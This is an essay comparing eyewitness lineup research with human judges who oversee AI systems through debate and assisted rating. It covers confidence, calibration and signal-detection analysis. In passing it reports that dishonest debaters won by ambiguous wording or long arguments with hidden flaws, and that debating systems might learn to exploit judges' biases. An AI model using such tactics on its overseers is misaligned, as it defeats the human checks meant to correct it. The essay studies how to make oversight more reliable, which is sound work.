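# What eyewitness science implies for human judges in scalable oversight

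## Human judges of AI outputs and witnesses at a police lineup

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably check unaided. In most of its methods, a person called the judge finally decides whether an AI system's output is right, or which of two AI systems arguing against each other is right. Often nobody can check that decision soon afterwards, so people may rely on how confident the judge is. Police and courts have long relied on eyewitnesses' confidence in the same way, and since the 1970s psychologists have run experiments to find out when a confident witness is likely to have picked the right person.

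### Why AI developers ask people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs like those they preferred. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, explain that nobody can write down precise rules for what people value, so developers ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better and train a model on the answers. Developers also use human judgement in other training methods and to filter training data. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

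Irving and Askell list four reasons people give wrong answers. A person may answer from bias or quick intuition. The question may need medical or legal knowledge that the person lacks. It may need more calculation than anyone can manage, as with designing the best transit system for a city. Or the right answer may depend on how a particular community works. Gaps in knowledge and in calculation matter more as AI systems improve. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

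Other distortions have little to do with expertise. An irrelevant third option can change which of two things people prefer, a number they have just seen can pull their estimates towards it, and many people stop looking once they find something good enough. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that these effects also distort the feedback that trains AI systems, and that researchers have rarely applied what psychologists know about them to the rating of open-ended text.

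### Debate, consultancy and assisted rating

Debate is the best-known proposal for getting better judgments from a weak judge. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and names the winner. Developers train each system to beat the other. The hope is that truth has the advantage, because an opponent can expose a lie. In Irving and Askell's toy example, the systems argue over whether to go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow the point about passports and perhaps check it, but does not have to think of it unaided.

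Experimenters use consultancy mainly as a comparison. A single AI adviser tries to convince the judge of one answer, and the experimenters make it argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. This is closer to ordinary chatbot use, and a judge who always defers does exactly as well as the adviser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, chose the open variant to study judges who know that the model is usually right. They worry about automation bias, the habit of assuming that a machine's answer is correct and giving too little attention to signs that it is not.

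AI systems can also help a judge without competing against each other. Model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Shi and colleagues tested two other kinds of help on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, with 416 raters who also reported their confidence on a five-point scale. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. Others worked through a task the model had split into parts, with its answers already filled in where it was confident.

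Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the questions without help, 61.7% with candidate answers, and 64.5% with split tasks. But on questions that the model being checked got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with split tasks. On questions that the model got right, accuracy rose. Shi and colleagues do not present these comparisons as proof that the help caused the change, but the pattern is bad for oversight because a human check is most useful where the AI is wrong.

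Debate and similar protocols also assume that, once a hard question is broken into smaller ones, one person can judge each of those correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on hard research questions, experts may disagree even about the smaller questions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such a protocol in production, so almost everything known about judges comes from experiments.

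### What happens at a lineup

Police run an identification test when they have a suspect, who may or may not be the offender. The simplest test is a showup, in which officers present the suspect alone, usually near the scene and soon after the crime, and the witness says whether this is the offender. A showup is suggestive because a witness who is shown only one person can infer that the police think that person did it.

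In a lineup, the suspect appears among fillers, people the police know are innocent. American police mostly use photographs. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) describes the usual format as six portraits, one of the suspect and five of fillers. British lineups commonly have nine faces. Officers should choose fillers who fit the witness's description. If only the suspect fits it, a witness can pick him out just by remembering the description. The officer shows the photographs together or one at a time, and the witness picks the suspect, a filler or nobody. The officer should then ask how sure the witness is. In a 2020 survey by the National Policing Institute, 84% of the agencies that used photo lineups collected these confidence statements, though only 187 agencies replied, about 22% of those asked.

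Fillers are known to be innocent, so picking one is always a mistake, and everyone involved can know it at once. Picking the suspect may be right or wrong. Picking nobody may be a failure to recognise the offender, or the correct response to a lineup that does not contain him. In 11 field studies covering 6,734 real lineups, witnesses picked the suspect about 41% of the time, a filler 24% and nobody 35%. Gary Wells, a psychologist who has worked on the subject since the 1970s, gave these figures in a 2017 address that the Association for Psychological Science (APS) reported in *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*. So 37% of the witnesses who picked someone picked a filler. Their true error rate must be at least that high, since some of the suspects they picked were presumably innocent too. A showup presents the suspect without fillers, so a mistaken identification looks the same as a correct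 one.

The case of Uriah Courtney, which the National Academies use as their illustration, shows most of what can go wrong with an eyewitness identification. A stranger with a goatee had sexually assaulted a teenager. Only two of the five fillers in the photo lineup had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. The officer showing the photographs knew which man was the suspect. The victim said that Courtney's photograph was "most similar", that she was "not sure", and that her confidence was 60%. By the trial she was sure and said she would never forget his face. Courtney served eight years before DNA evidence excluded him and pointed to another man, who lived near the scene.

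### Mock crimes and ground truth

Most police cases have no DNA evidence, so nobody can say for certain whether a witness who picked the suspect was right. Psychologists therefore stage mock thefts, which participants watch live or on video before later viewing a lineup. Because the experimenters know who did it, they can mark every response right or wrong and test whether confidence, speed or anything else about a witness is related to accuracy. They also assign some participants to a lineup that contains the offender and others to one that does not. The second group is needed to learn how witnesses respond when the police suspect the wrong person.

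*Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment with 200 witnesses that shows how much that second group matters. All the witnesses were told that the offender might not be in the lineup. Half saw a lineup that included him, and 54% of them picked him while 21% picked nobody. The other witnesses saw the same photographs with his removed and not replaced. If everyone who picked the offender had truly recognised him, about 75% (54% plus 21%) should have picked nobody when he was absent, but only 32% did. The share picking one particular filler rose from 13% with the offender present to 38% without him.

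Wells and colleagues take this as evidence that witnesses tend to make relative judgments. They look for the person who most resembles the offender, and every lineup has someone who fits best. The result also means that a 54% success rate, taken alone, greatly overstates those witnesses' ability.

DNA testing weakened the long-standing argument by police and prosecutors that real witnesses would be more careful than students watching a staged theft. Of the more than 375 people in the United States whom DNA has cleared after conviction, about 70% had been convicted partly on mistaken identifications, by the National Academies' count. These cases prove that real witnesses make confident mistakes with grave results, but they cannot show how often, because nobody knows how many other identifications were correct. Laboratories also cannot reproduce the fear of a real assault, so the National Academies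 think experiments may understate some effects, such as a weapon drawing a witness's eyes away from the face. Mock crimes are therefore better for comparing lineup procedures than for estimating how often real witnesses err.

### The lineup as an experiment

In *Applied Eyewitness-Testimony Research*, Wells (1978) distinguished system variables, which the justice system controls, from estimator variables, which it does not. System variables include the choice of fillers and the instructions given to the witness. Estimator variables include the lighting, the distance, and whether the witness and the offender are of different races. Wells argued that research on system variables would usually be more useful, because police can prevent mistakes by changing a bad procedure, while a court that learns the street was dark can only trust the witness less.

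Confidence has features of both groups. Researchers traditionally counted it as an estimator variable because it belongs to the witness, but the National Academies note that the way police run the test also affects it. Police can therefore make a witness's confidence less reliable as evidence.

The division carries over to AI oversight, though this is an inference and nobody has measured how well it holds. A protocol's designer controls what the judge sees, in what order, and what the judge hears about the AI's record. Shi and colleagues were setting system variables when they shuffled the candidate answers and hid the model's own confidence from raters. The designer can't control how difficult the question is, just as police can't control the lighting at a crime. Overseers are better placed than the police in one respect, because an AI developer can choose its judges while a detective has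 to rely on whoever was there.

In 1990 Wells and C. A. Elizabeth Luus extended the idea of controlling the procedure by comparing a lineup to a psychology experiment. Police start with the hypothesis that the suspect is the offender. They then assemble materials, instruct a subject, run the procedure, record the response and decide whether it supports the hypothesis. The comparison is useful because scientists already know much about how experiments go wrong, and a lineup can go wrong in the same ways. The last column below applies the comparison to AI oversight, again by inference.

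| Part of an experiment | Police lineup | Oversight protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | The officer in charge | Whoever runs the protocol |
| Hypothesis | The suspect is the offender | The AI output is correct |
| Subject | The witness | The judge |
| Materials | Photographs of the suspect and fillers | Answers, arguments and any AI help |
| Data | The choice and the stated confidence | The verdict and the stated confidence |
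| Control test | A lineup made up only of fillers | Outputs with seeded errors, mistakes the experimenter planted |

An experiment is flawed if the subject can guess the hypothesis, and an officer running a lineup can introduce this flaw by glancing at the suspect's photograph. Recchia and colleagues describe a closely similar problem in AI debate. Ideally, a judge would not know which side the untrusted model itself favours, but in practice judges will often have seen the model's answer or have a fair idea of it. Another flaw is recording only the results that support the hypothesis, as when police emphasise a witness who picks the suspect and disregard one who picks nobody.

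Wells and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a lineup to an experiment has a weakness, because a scientist can test as many subjects as needed, while a crime may have only one witness. Oversight is easier in this respect too, since several judges can review the same output.

### Are people good enough as judges?

Irving and Askell put that question to AI researchers in 2019. They guessed that in a debate between AI systems, honest arguments would win if the judge's ability was above some threshold, and the result would be better than the judge could reach alone. Below that threshold, the systems would learn to exploit the judge's biases. Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above the threshold, and they said it might vary widely between questions.

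Irving and Askell proposed to test this with the same logic as a mock crime. The experimenters ask questions to which they know the answer and the judge does not, make sure the wrong answer is plausible, and count how often the honest side wins. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters. In an early informal trial on theoretical computer science, even the layperson present throughout the debate picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater could not tell and so never corrected the mistake. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate, and they also proposed searching for unusually skilled judges.

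AISI has since turned the question into a list of research problems. Under "systematic human error", it assumes that the model knows more than its raters about the task and that each output has a quality that somebody could in principle establish. It then asks how to get good training signals from judges with limited attention, fixed habits of thought and moral blind spots. In a separate part of the agenda, AISI calls for testing oversight protocols on people and cites earlier human studies at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous wording or long arguments whose flaw was hard to find.

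AISI's list of problems includes whether to weight training signals by raters' confidence. A developer could give less weight to a rater's unsure choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Discounting unsure choices helps only if the same rater's sure choices are right more often, and finding the unreliable raters requires questions with known answers. For eyewitnesses, Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, concluded that confidence and accuracy are strongly related when police test witnesses under "pristine" conditions. AISI leaves open whether weighting by confidence would improve AI training.

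## What it means for confidence to track accuracy

For decades most eyewitness researchers believed that a witness's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Many of them changed their minds, largely because they began using different statistics. Confident witnesses can be right far more often than unsure ones even when the correlation between confidence and accuracy in the same data is weak.

### From .00 to .41

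Early experimenters scored each witness's decision as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and correlated the scores with the witnesses' confidence ratings. This point-biserial correlation is an ordinary correlation coefficient (r) where one variable has only two values. It is 0 if right and wrong witnesses are equally confident on average, and it rises towards 1 as their ratings separate. In studies from the late 1970s it generally fell between .00 and .20.

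Those studies pooled everyone who had looked at a lineup, including witnesses who picked nobody. *Choosing, Confidence, and Accuracy* (Sporer, 1995) combined 30 staged-event studies and separated the witnesses who picked someone, called "choosers", from the rest. The correlation between confidence and accuracy for choosers was about .41, and in every study correct choosers were more confident on average than mistaken ones. Choosers also matter most in court, since someone who picked nobody does not testify to having recognised the defendant.

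A correlation of .41 is conventionally considered between a medium and a large effect. But in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells quote a series of later papers that cite Sporer's result as evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. American courts took the same view. In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court advised trial courts to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, because of what it called a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation".

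A correlation of .41 gives the pessimistic reading some support, because it means that confidence accounts for only about 17% of the variance in accuracy. But a juror who hears how confident one witness is needs to know how often witnesses that confident are right, and the correlation doesn't measure that. It compares the average confidence of witnesses who were right with that of witnesses who were wrong, and a juror doesn't know which kind is testifying.

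### How perfect calibration can give a low correlation

Juslin, Olsson and Winman made this argument in 1996, as Wixted and Wells recount. They also showed, more damagingly, that r can be low even when confidence matches accuracy exactly. Witnesses are perfectly calibrated if those who say they are 60% sure are right 60% of the time, those who say 80% are right 80% of the time, and so on. Even then, r can take almost any value, depending on how often witnesses use each part of the scale.

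A small calculation shows why. For perfectly calibrated people, the covariance of confidence and accuracy equals the variance of confidence, so the correlation reduces to a ratio of standard deviations:

r = SD of confidence ÷ SD of accuracy

Suppose some calibrated judges of AI outputs state either 60% or 70% confidence, equally often. The standard deviation of their confidence is .05. They are right 65% of the time overall, so the standard deviation of their accuracy scores is √(.65 × .35), or about .48. For calibrated judges, dividing the first figure by the second gives the correlation between confidence and accuracy, so r is about .10. Suppose other calibrated judges state either 5% or 95%, again equally often. Their standard deviations are .45 and .50, so r is .90. Both groups' stated confidence can be taken at face value, even though the correlations are very different.

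Still, the low correlation reflects a real limitation of the judges who say 60% or 70%. They report their uncertainty accurately, but their confidence does little to separate good verdicts from bad. A developer who kept only their 70% verdicts would raise accuracy from 65% to just 70%. Correlation also doesn't show whether the stated percentages are accurate. If the judges who say 5% or 95% said 60% and 70% instead, r would still be .90, but their "60%" verdicts would be right only 5% of the time.

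Eyewitness experiments tend to produce a narrow spread of confidence. Participants in the same condition usually watch the same video and wait equally long for the lineup, so most of them have memories of similar quality. Real witnesses vary much more, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy is higher in experiments that vary viewing conditions widely.

Most eyewitness correlations also compare different people, because each witness makes only one or two identifications. People may use the confidence scale differently, so one person's "80%" may be another's "60%". In a 1984 experiment described by Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989), Stephenson calculated the correlation separately for each person. It averaged .48, though it varied a lot between people. Smith and colleagues doubted that such findings would extend from verbal learning to witnesses of a crime. I infer that the findings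 may apply better to judges of AI outputs, because one judge gives many verdicts and most of the material is text.

Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses*, later compared the two measures across many studies and found them only weakly related, so we can infer little about a study's calibration from its correlation. Even with better statistics, confidence sometimes tracks accuracy poorly. When Olsson and Juslin asked people to recognise a voice instead of a face, the participants were overconfident even in easy tasks, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

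### Accuracy at each level of confidence

After 1996 many researchers switched to calibration curves, which plot the percentage of correct decisions against stated confidence. For choosers, the usual formula at any one level of confidence is:

calibration accuracy = correct suspect picks ÷ (correct suspect picks + filler picks)

Researchers always count filler picks from lineups without the offender, and some also count those from lineups that contain him. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlations between confidence and accuracy were only .32 and .36 for witnesses who picked someone from the lineup, but accuracy rose from 27% among the least confident to 85% among the most confident.

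A calibration curve is the right tool for studying how well witnesses know their own memory. From a witness's point of view, picking a filler is a mistake like any other, and a sensible confidence rating allows for it. A jury's position is different, because nobody stands trial after a filler pick. Mickes, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis*, therefore recommends that jurors and court judges look at a curve that leaves filler picks out. She calls it the confidence-accuracy characteristic, or CAC:

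suspect-identification accuracy = guilty-suspect picks ÷ (guilty-suspect picks + innocent-suspect picks)

Many experiments have no designated innocent suspect, so researchers count all the picks from lineups without the offender and divide by the number of faces. This assumes that the lineup is fair and that an innocent suspect would attract no more than an equal share of the picks.

Leaving out picks of fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent, can greatly raise measured accuracy. Wixted and Wells give an example with eight-person lineups, in which highly confident witnesses make 80 correct picks when the offender is present and 80 wrong picks when he is absent. Calibration accuracy counts all of these picks, so it is 80 ÷ 160, or 50%. Only about ten of the wrong picks would land on an innocent suspect, so suspect-identification accuracy is 80 ÷ 90, or 89%. If those witnesses had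 all said they were 75% sure, a researcher could call them overconfident by the first measure and underconfident by the second.

In another invented data set, 30 choosers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and r is .36. Accuracy rises from 33% at the lowest rating to 80% at the highest if filler picks count as errors, and from 50% to 100% if they are excluded. With fillers excluded, witnesses who remembered nothing and picked faces at random would also be right 50% of the time if half the lineups contained the offender, because they would pick guilty and innocent suspects equally often. More generally, a CAC curve for such witnesses starts at the base rate, the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty.

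A judge who accepts or rejects a single AI output, or picks one side of a debate, has no fillers to absorb mistakes. Every wrong acceptance counts in full, as it does when a witness wrongly says yes at a showup. We can infer that a CAC figure from lineups doesn't apply directly to these judges. In the eight-person example, the figure rises from 50% to 89% only because it leaves out seven-eighths of the errors, with no improvement in the witnesses' memories.

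### Why strong evidence produces both confidence and accuracy

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains why confidence should track accuracy. A witness who looks at a face senses how strongly it matches memory. The witness picks the face if the match is strong enough to pass a threshold, and is more confident the further it passes. Guilty suspects produce stronger matches on average than innocent ones, so the strongest matches come mostly from guilty suspects. Confidence and accuracy rise together because both depend on the strength of the match.

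The model can describe a judge who reads AI answers one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Suppose the judge's sense of how strong the case is for each answer can be expressed as a number. These numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1.5 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The judge accepts any answer that scores above 1.0, with high confidence if it scores above 2.0. All of these values are invented for illustration.

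| Strength of evidence | Judge's response | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Accuracy if half of all answers are correct | Accuracy if one in ten is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.0 | Accept, high confidence | 30.9% | 2.3% | 93% | 60% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | Accept, medium confidence | 19.1% | 4.4% | 81% | 33% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | Accept, low confidence | 19.1% | 9.2% | 68% | 19% |
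| Below 1.0 | Reject | 30.9% | 84.1% | – | – |

A correct answer passes 2.0 if it lands half a standard deviation above its own average, which happens 30.9% of the time. A wrong answer has to land two standard deviations above its average, which happens 2.3% of the time. If half of all answers are correct, the accuracy of high-confidence acceptances is:

(.309 × .5) ÷ (.309 × .5 + .023 × .5) ≈ 93%

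If only one answer in ten is correct, the same judge with the same standards gets:

(.309 × .1) ÷ (.309 × .1 + .023 × .9) ≈ 60%

In the second case, wrong answers are nine times as common as correct ones, so the few that feel convincing make up a large part of what the judge accepts, even though the judge is just as able and careful as in the first. To get back to 93%, the judge would have to save high confidence for evidence above about 3.66, and only 1.5% of correct answers are that convincing.

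Accuracy still rises with confidence in both cases. A judge who reported being 93%, 81% and 68% sure at the three levels of acceptance would be perfectly calibrated when half the answers were correct, but badly overconfident when only one in ten was. A developer who checks judges on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can therefore get a calibration curve that is inaccurate in use, where the proportions may differ. The model also assumes that nobody has selected the wrong answers for looking right, which would make them more convincing on average.

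Wixted and Wells apply the same formula, Bayes's theorem, to a lineup experiment that Wetmore and colleagues published in 2015. As the base rate of guilty suspects goes from 30% to 80%, the chance that an identified suspect is guilty rises from 63% to 94% for witnesses with low confidence, and from 88% to 98.5% for witnesses with high confidence. The gap between the two groups shrinks from about 25 points to under 5. Confidence is most useful when many suspects are innocent, but that is also when a confident witness is most likely to be wrong, and police rarely know their own base rate.

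### Discrimination and the ROC curve

The base rate has no effect on how well the judge in the example tells correct answers from wrong ones. That ability is discrimination, and signal detection theory measures it by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = (mean for correct answers − mean for wrong answers) ÷ SD

Here d′ is 1.5. Colloff, Wilson and Flowe (2021), in *Legal System v. Eyewitness*, give the same formula for guilty and innocent suspects, and use it to explain how a lineup might help a witness. Everyone in a lineup fits the description, so a witness with a strong memory finds all the faces somewhat familiar and one with a weak memory finds none of them very familiar. Under one model, witnesses find the best-matching face and judge how far it stands out from the average of all the faces. Subtracting the average removes much of the variation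 unrelated to guilt, which reduces the standard deviation and increases d′.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows discrimination across different levels of caution. For the judge in the table, the first point counts only high-confidence acceptances, which include 31% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. Adding medium-confidence acceptances raises these shares to 50% and 7%, and adding low-confidence ones raises them to 69% and 16%. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. A judge who guessed would stay on the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. The area under the complete curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer feels more convincing to the judge than a randomly chosen wrong one, about 86% in this example. Eyewitness researchers usually compare only part of the area, because even witnesses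 who always picked someone would seldom pick the innocent suspect in a fair lineup.

Before researchers adopted ROC curves, they often compared lineup procedures by the diagnosticity ratio, which Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012) define as the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. They considered a procedure better if its ratio was higher. Mickes and colleagues object that the ratio depends on caution as well as ability. For the same answers, the judge in the table has a ratio of about 13.6 when only high-confidence acceptances count and about 4.4 when all acceptances count. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) go further, writing that the older measures misled the field about reform and led it to undervalue confidence.

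According to Mickes, jurors need the CAC because they have one identification to weigh, while legislators and police chiefs need the ROC curve because they have to choose a procedure for thousands of future witnesses. If two procedures give equally accurate high-confidence identifications, a juror has no reason to care which one the police used. But a police chief does, because out of 1,000 witnesses, one procedure might produce 300 such identifications and the other only 150. Colloff and colleagues think real procedures differ in a similar way. High-confidence identifications seem to be about equally reliable whether witnesses see the photographs all together or one at a time, but the ROC curve is usually higher when witnesses see them together.

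Wixted and Mickes (2015) add that the choice between procedures does not depend on the base rate. A procedure that identifies more of the guilty and fewer of the innocent is better at telling the two groups apart, however many there are of each. By inference, the same division applies to oversight. A developer choosing between protocols needs the ROC curve, while someone deciding whether to act on a verdict needs to know how accurate verdicts are at that level of confidence, given a realistic base rate.

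Some eyewitness researchers object to the usual ROC curve for lineups because it uses only suspect picks. Filler picks and rejections are also evidence, since both make it less likely that the suspect is guilty, and some researchers have devised alternatives that include them. This dispute matters less for a judge who accepts or rejects each output, because there are no fillers and the curve already uses every response.

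### Good calibration with poor discrimination

A judge who says "50%" about every output, when half of them are correct, is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't help separate correct outputs from wrong ones. If the judge instead says "51%" about every correct output and "49%" about every wrong one, the ratings separate them perfectly but are badly calibrated. Real people are less extreme, but experiments also show that good calibration and the ability to separate correct from wrong don't always go together.

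Mickes reanalysed an experiment in which one research assistant approached members of the public while a second stayed in view for either 5 or 90 seconds. The participants then tried to pick the second assistant out of a lineup. Those who had 90 seconds discriminated better, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .053). Those who had only 5 seconds seem to have allowed for their poor view. They made high-confidence identifications less often, but these were correct about as often as the high-confidence identifications made after 90 seconds.

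The model can reproduce this pattern. Suppose d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.0 because the questions are harder, and half of the answers are still correct. A judge who raises the bar for high confidence from 2.0 to about 2.76 keeps high-confidence accuracy at 93%, but the share of correct answers that pass the bar falls from 31% to 4%. So a protocol's confident verdicts can be highly accurate even if it seldom produces them.

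Mickes also compared showups with six-person lineups in an experiment with 500 students, who had seen four faces for three seconds each. Confidence matched accuracy more closely in the showups, but the lineups gave better discrimination, and high-confidence identifications from them were more accurate. She argues that the lineup is the better procedure because courts care more about accuracy than about how closely confidence matches it. The same reasoning seems right for AI oversight. If a judge's "70%" verdicts are reliably right 90% of the time, a developer can correct the label, but relabelling won't help a judge who can't tell good outputs from bad.

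### One verdict at a time

Calibration describes a group of verdicts, and any one verdict in the group may be much safer or riskier than the average. In the example with half the answers correct, high-confidence acceptances are right 93% of the time. But within that group, an answer that only just reaches 2.0 has an 87% chance of being correct, and one that reaches 3.0 has a 97% chance.

Response time can sometimes help separate accurate from inaccurate judgments made with the same confidence. Seale-Carlisle, Colloff and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence and Response Time as Indicators of Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, showed people a video of a man spraying graffiti, tested them with a six-person lineup, and analysed the results of 890 participants. Among people who picked someone from the lineup, those who took more than 15 seconds were less accurate than those who took under 5, both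 at high confidence and at lower confidence. The differences were statistically significant only when the researchers counted every pick from the lineups without the offender, because estimated picks of an innocent suspect were too few to test. Still, the result suggests that a slow "90%" should carry less weight than a fast one.

Averages can also hide differences between judges. Suppose two judges each give 100 verdicts at 80% confidence, and one is right 95 times and the other 65 times. Together they are right 160 times out of 200, or 80%, so the pooled calibration curve looks perfect although neither judge is calibrated. The same thing happens if one judge answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, all at 80% confidence, and is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. Most of the errors are then on the hard questions, where a developer most needs the judge to be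 right.

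## When an eyewitness's confidence can be trusted

In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, John Wixted and Gary Wells make two claims about witnesses who pick the suspect from a lineup. If the lineup is the first test of the witness's memory, nothing has contaminated that memory, and the police follow five rules, then a highly confident identification is very likely to be right. An identification made with low confidence is error-prone whatever procedure the police used. Wixted and Wells call the five rules "pristine" conditions:

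1. The lineup contains only one suspect.
2. The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
3. The officer warns the witness that the offender might not be in the lineup.
4. The officer running the lineup does not know which person is the suspect (double-blind testing).
5. The witness states their confidence at the time of the identification.

In *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, Loftus and Greenspan (2017) expected the collaboration between Wixted and Wells to surprise many colleagues, because the two had argued for years.

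Only initial confidence counts under this thesis. The jury in the Courtney case should have treated the victim as a witness who was 60% sure, however certain she was by the trial. Low initial confidence also outweighs good viewing conditions. If a witness hesitates over the suspect's photograph, the suspect's face is probably a poor match for the one she remembers, even if she watched the offender for a long time in good light.

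### Fair and unfair lineups in the laboratory

Wixted and Wells collected 20 laboratory studies in which adults viewed lineups designed to be fair and rated their confidence within five minutes. Fifteen of the studies used a scale from 0 to 100. On average, suspect identifications made with 90–100% confidence were correct 97.1% of the time, compared with 63.7% for those made with 0–20% confidence. The high-confidence figure varied little between studies, from 94.2% to 99.7%, but the low-confidence figure ranged from 37.5% to 83.3%.

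These percentages leave out filler picks, so chance was about 50% in most of the studies, and the least confident witnesses did only a little better. Under the conversion formula Wixted and Wells used, 97.1% in a six-person lineup drops to about 85% if every pick from a lineup without the offender counts as an error. The lower figure seems the better comparison for a judge who picks one of several AI answers.

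Two experiments compared fair lineups with unfair ones. In the experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, identifications at the top of a seven-point confidence scale were 100% correct with fair lineups but 80% correct with lineups biased against the innocent suspect. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) showed people a video of an offender with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. High-confidence accuracy was about 66% when only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, and about 86% when every face had it or the researchers had covered it up on all of them. Wixted and Wells could not explain why accuracy in this experiment was lower than usual even with fair lineups, and they took it as a reminder that nobody fully understands what makes confident witnesses accurate.

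High confidence is also less reliable when an innocent suspect looks very like the offender. In one experiment by Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, the innocent suspect's photograph was the offender's with small changes to the hair colour, skin tone, nose and face shape. Only about 70% of high-confidence identifications were correct.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate of guilty suspects. Police can raise that rate by requiring some evidence before they put anyone in a lineup, so Wixted and Wells count it as a system variable. But in a national U.S. survey, more than a third of investigators thought they needed no evidence. When researchers examined 306 lineups in northern California, they found no earlier evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases.

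### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows who is guilty

Researchers who study real police lineups don't know which suspects are guilty, so they estimate correct identifications from how often witnesses pick fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent. In a fair lineup of six, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about a fifth as often as they pick the five fillers combined. If they pick suspects much more often than that, most of the extra picks must be of guilty people they recognised.

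This reasoning assumes that the suspect is a stranger to the witness and does not stand out in the lineup, that the officer cannot steer the witness, and that the witness did not see the suspect's face between the crime and the lineup. If any of these assumptions fails, witnesses may pick innocent suspects more often than fillers for reasons unrelated to the offender.

When Wixted and Wells wrote, they knew of only two field studies that had used fair, blind lineups and reported confidence. In the smaller one, from Hennepin County, Minnesota, 26 witnesses picked someone immediately and with absolute certainty from lineups of strangers. Twenty-five of them picked the suspect. If they had all been guessing, about four would have.

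The larger study covered 348 lineups run by the robbery division of the Houston Police Department in 2013. Witnesses who picked someone rated their choice "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative". To check whether the lineups were fair, the researchers showed 30 of them to 49 people who knew only the offender's description. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance.

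Witnesses who said "positive" picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Dividing 17 by five gives an estimate of about three innocent suspects among the 72, which leaves 69 (96%) guilty. Witnesses who said "weak tentative" picked the suspect 15 times and a filler 54 times, and the same calculation gives an estimate of about 11 innocent suspects among the 15. This method somewhat overstates the number of innocent suspects picked, because some of the filler picks came from lineups that contained the offender.

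A signal detection model can correct for this. Wixted and colleagues fitted one to the Houston data, assuming that innocent suspects match a witness's memory no better than fillers do, on average, and that the witness picks the best match if it is strong enough. They then searched for the combination of witness ability, confidence thresholds and base rate that best reproduced the counts. They could estimate the base rate this way because different combinations produce different patterns. For example, good witnesses and few guilty suspects produce confident suspect picks alongside many rejections, while weak witnesses and many guilty suspects produce more hesitant suspect picks. In the best fit, only 35% of suspects were guilty, and high-confidence identifications were about 97% accurate, compared with about 50% for low-confidence ones.

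*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) checked these estimates against a laboratory experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells with 6,230 participants. The experiment resembled the Houston study in many ways, except that the experimenters knew who was guilty. High-confidence identifications were again about 97% accurate. Wixted and Mickes then pooled the lineups with and without the offender, so that the model had only the information it would get from police records. The model estimated that 45% and 60% of suspects were guilty in two sets of lineups where the true figures were 50% and 61%. When they changed the mix so that 35% of suspects were guilty, the estimates were 32% and 37%.

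This is good evidence that the method works when lineups are fair, but it is harder to show that Houston's lineups were fair. Other researchers suspected that the innocent suspects often matched the witness's description better than the fillers did, or that some witnesses had already seen the suspect on social media. A second set of Houston lineups turned out to be somewhat biased, and the main analysis excluded it.

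Wixted and Mickes responded with a version of the model in which innocent suspects could be better matches than fillers. The fit didn't improve, and the estimated base rate stayed at 35%. The same model had correctly detected bias in simulated data, but those data included at least 100,000 decisions, while the Houston data included only 348. The result is evidence against a large bias in the Houston lineups, but weaker evidence against a small one.

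### Witnesses with a poor view

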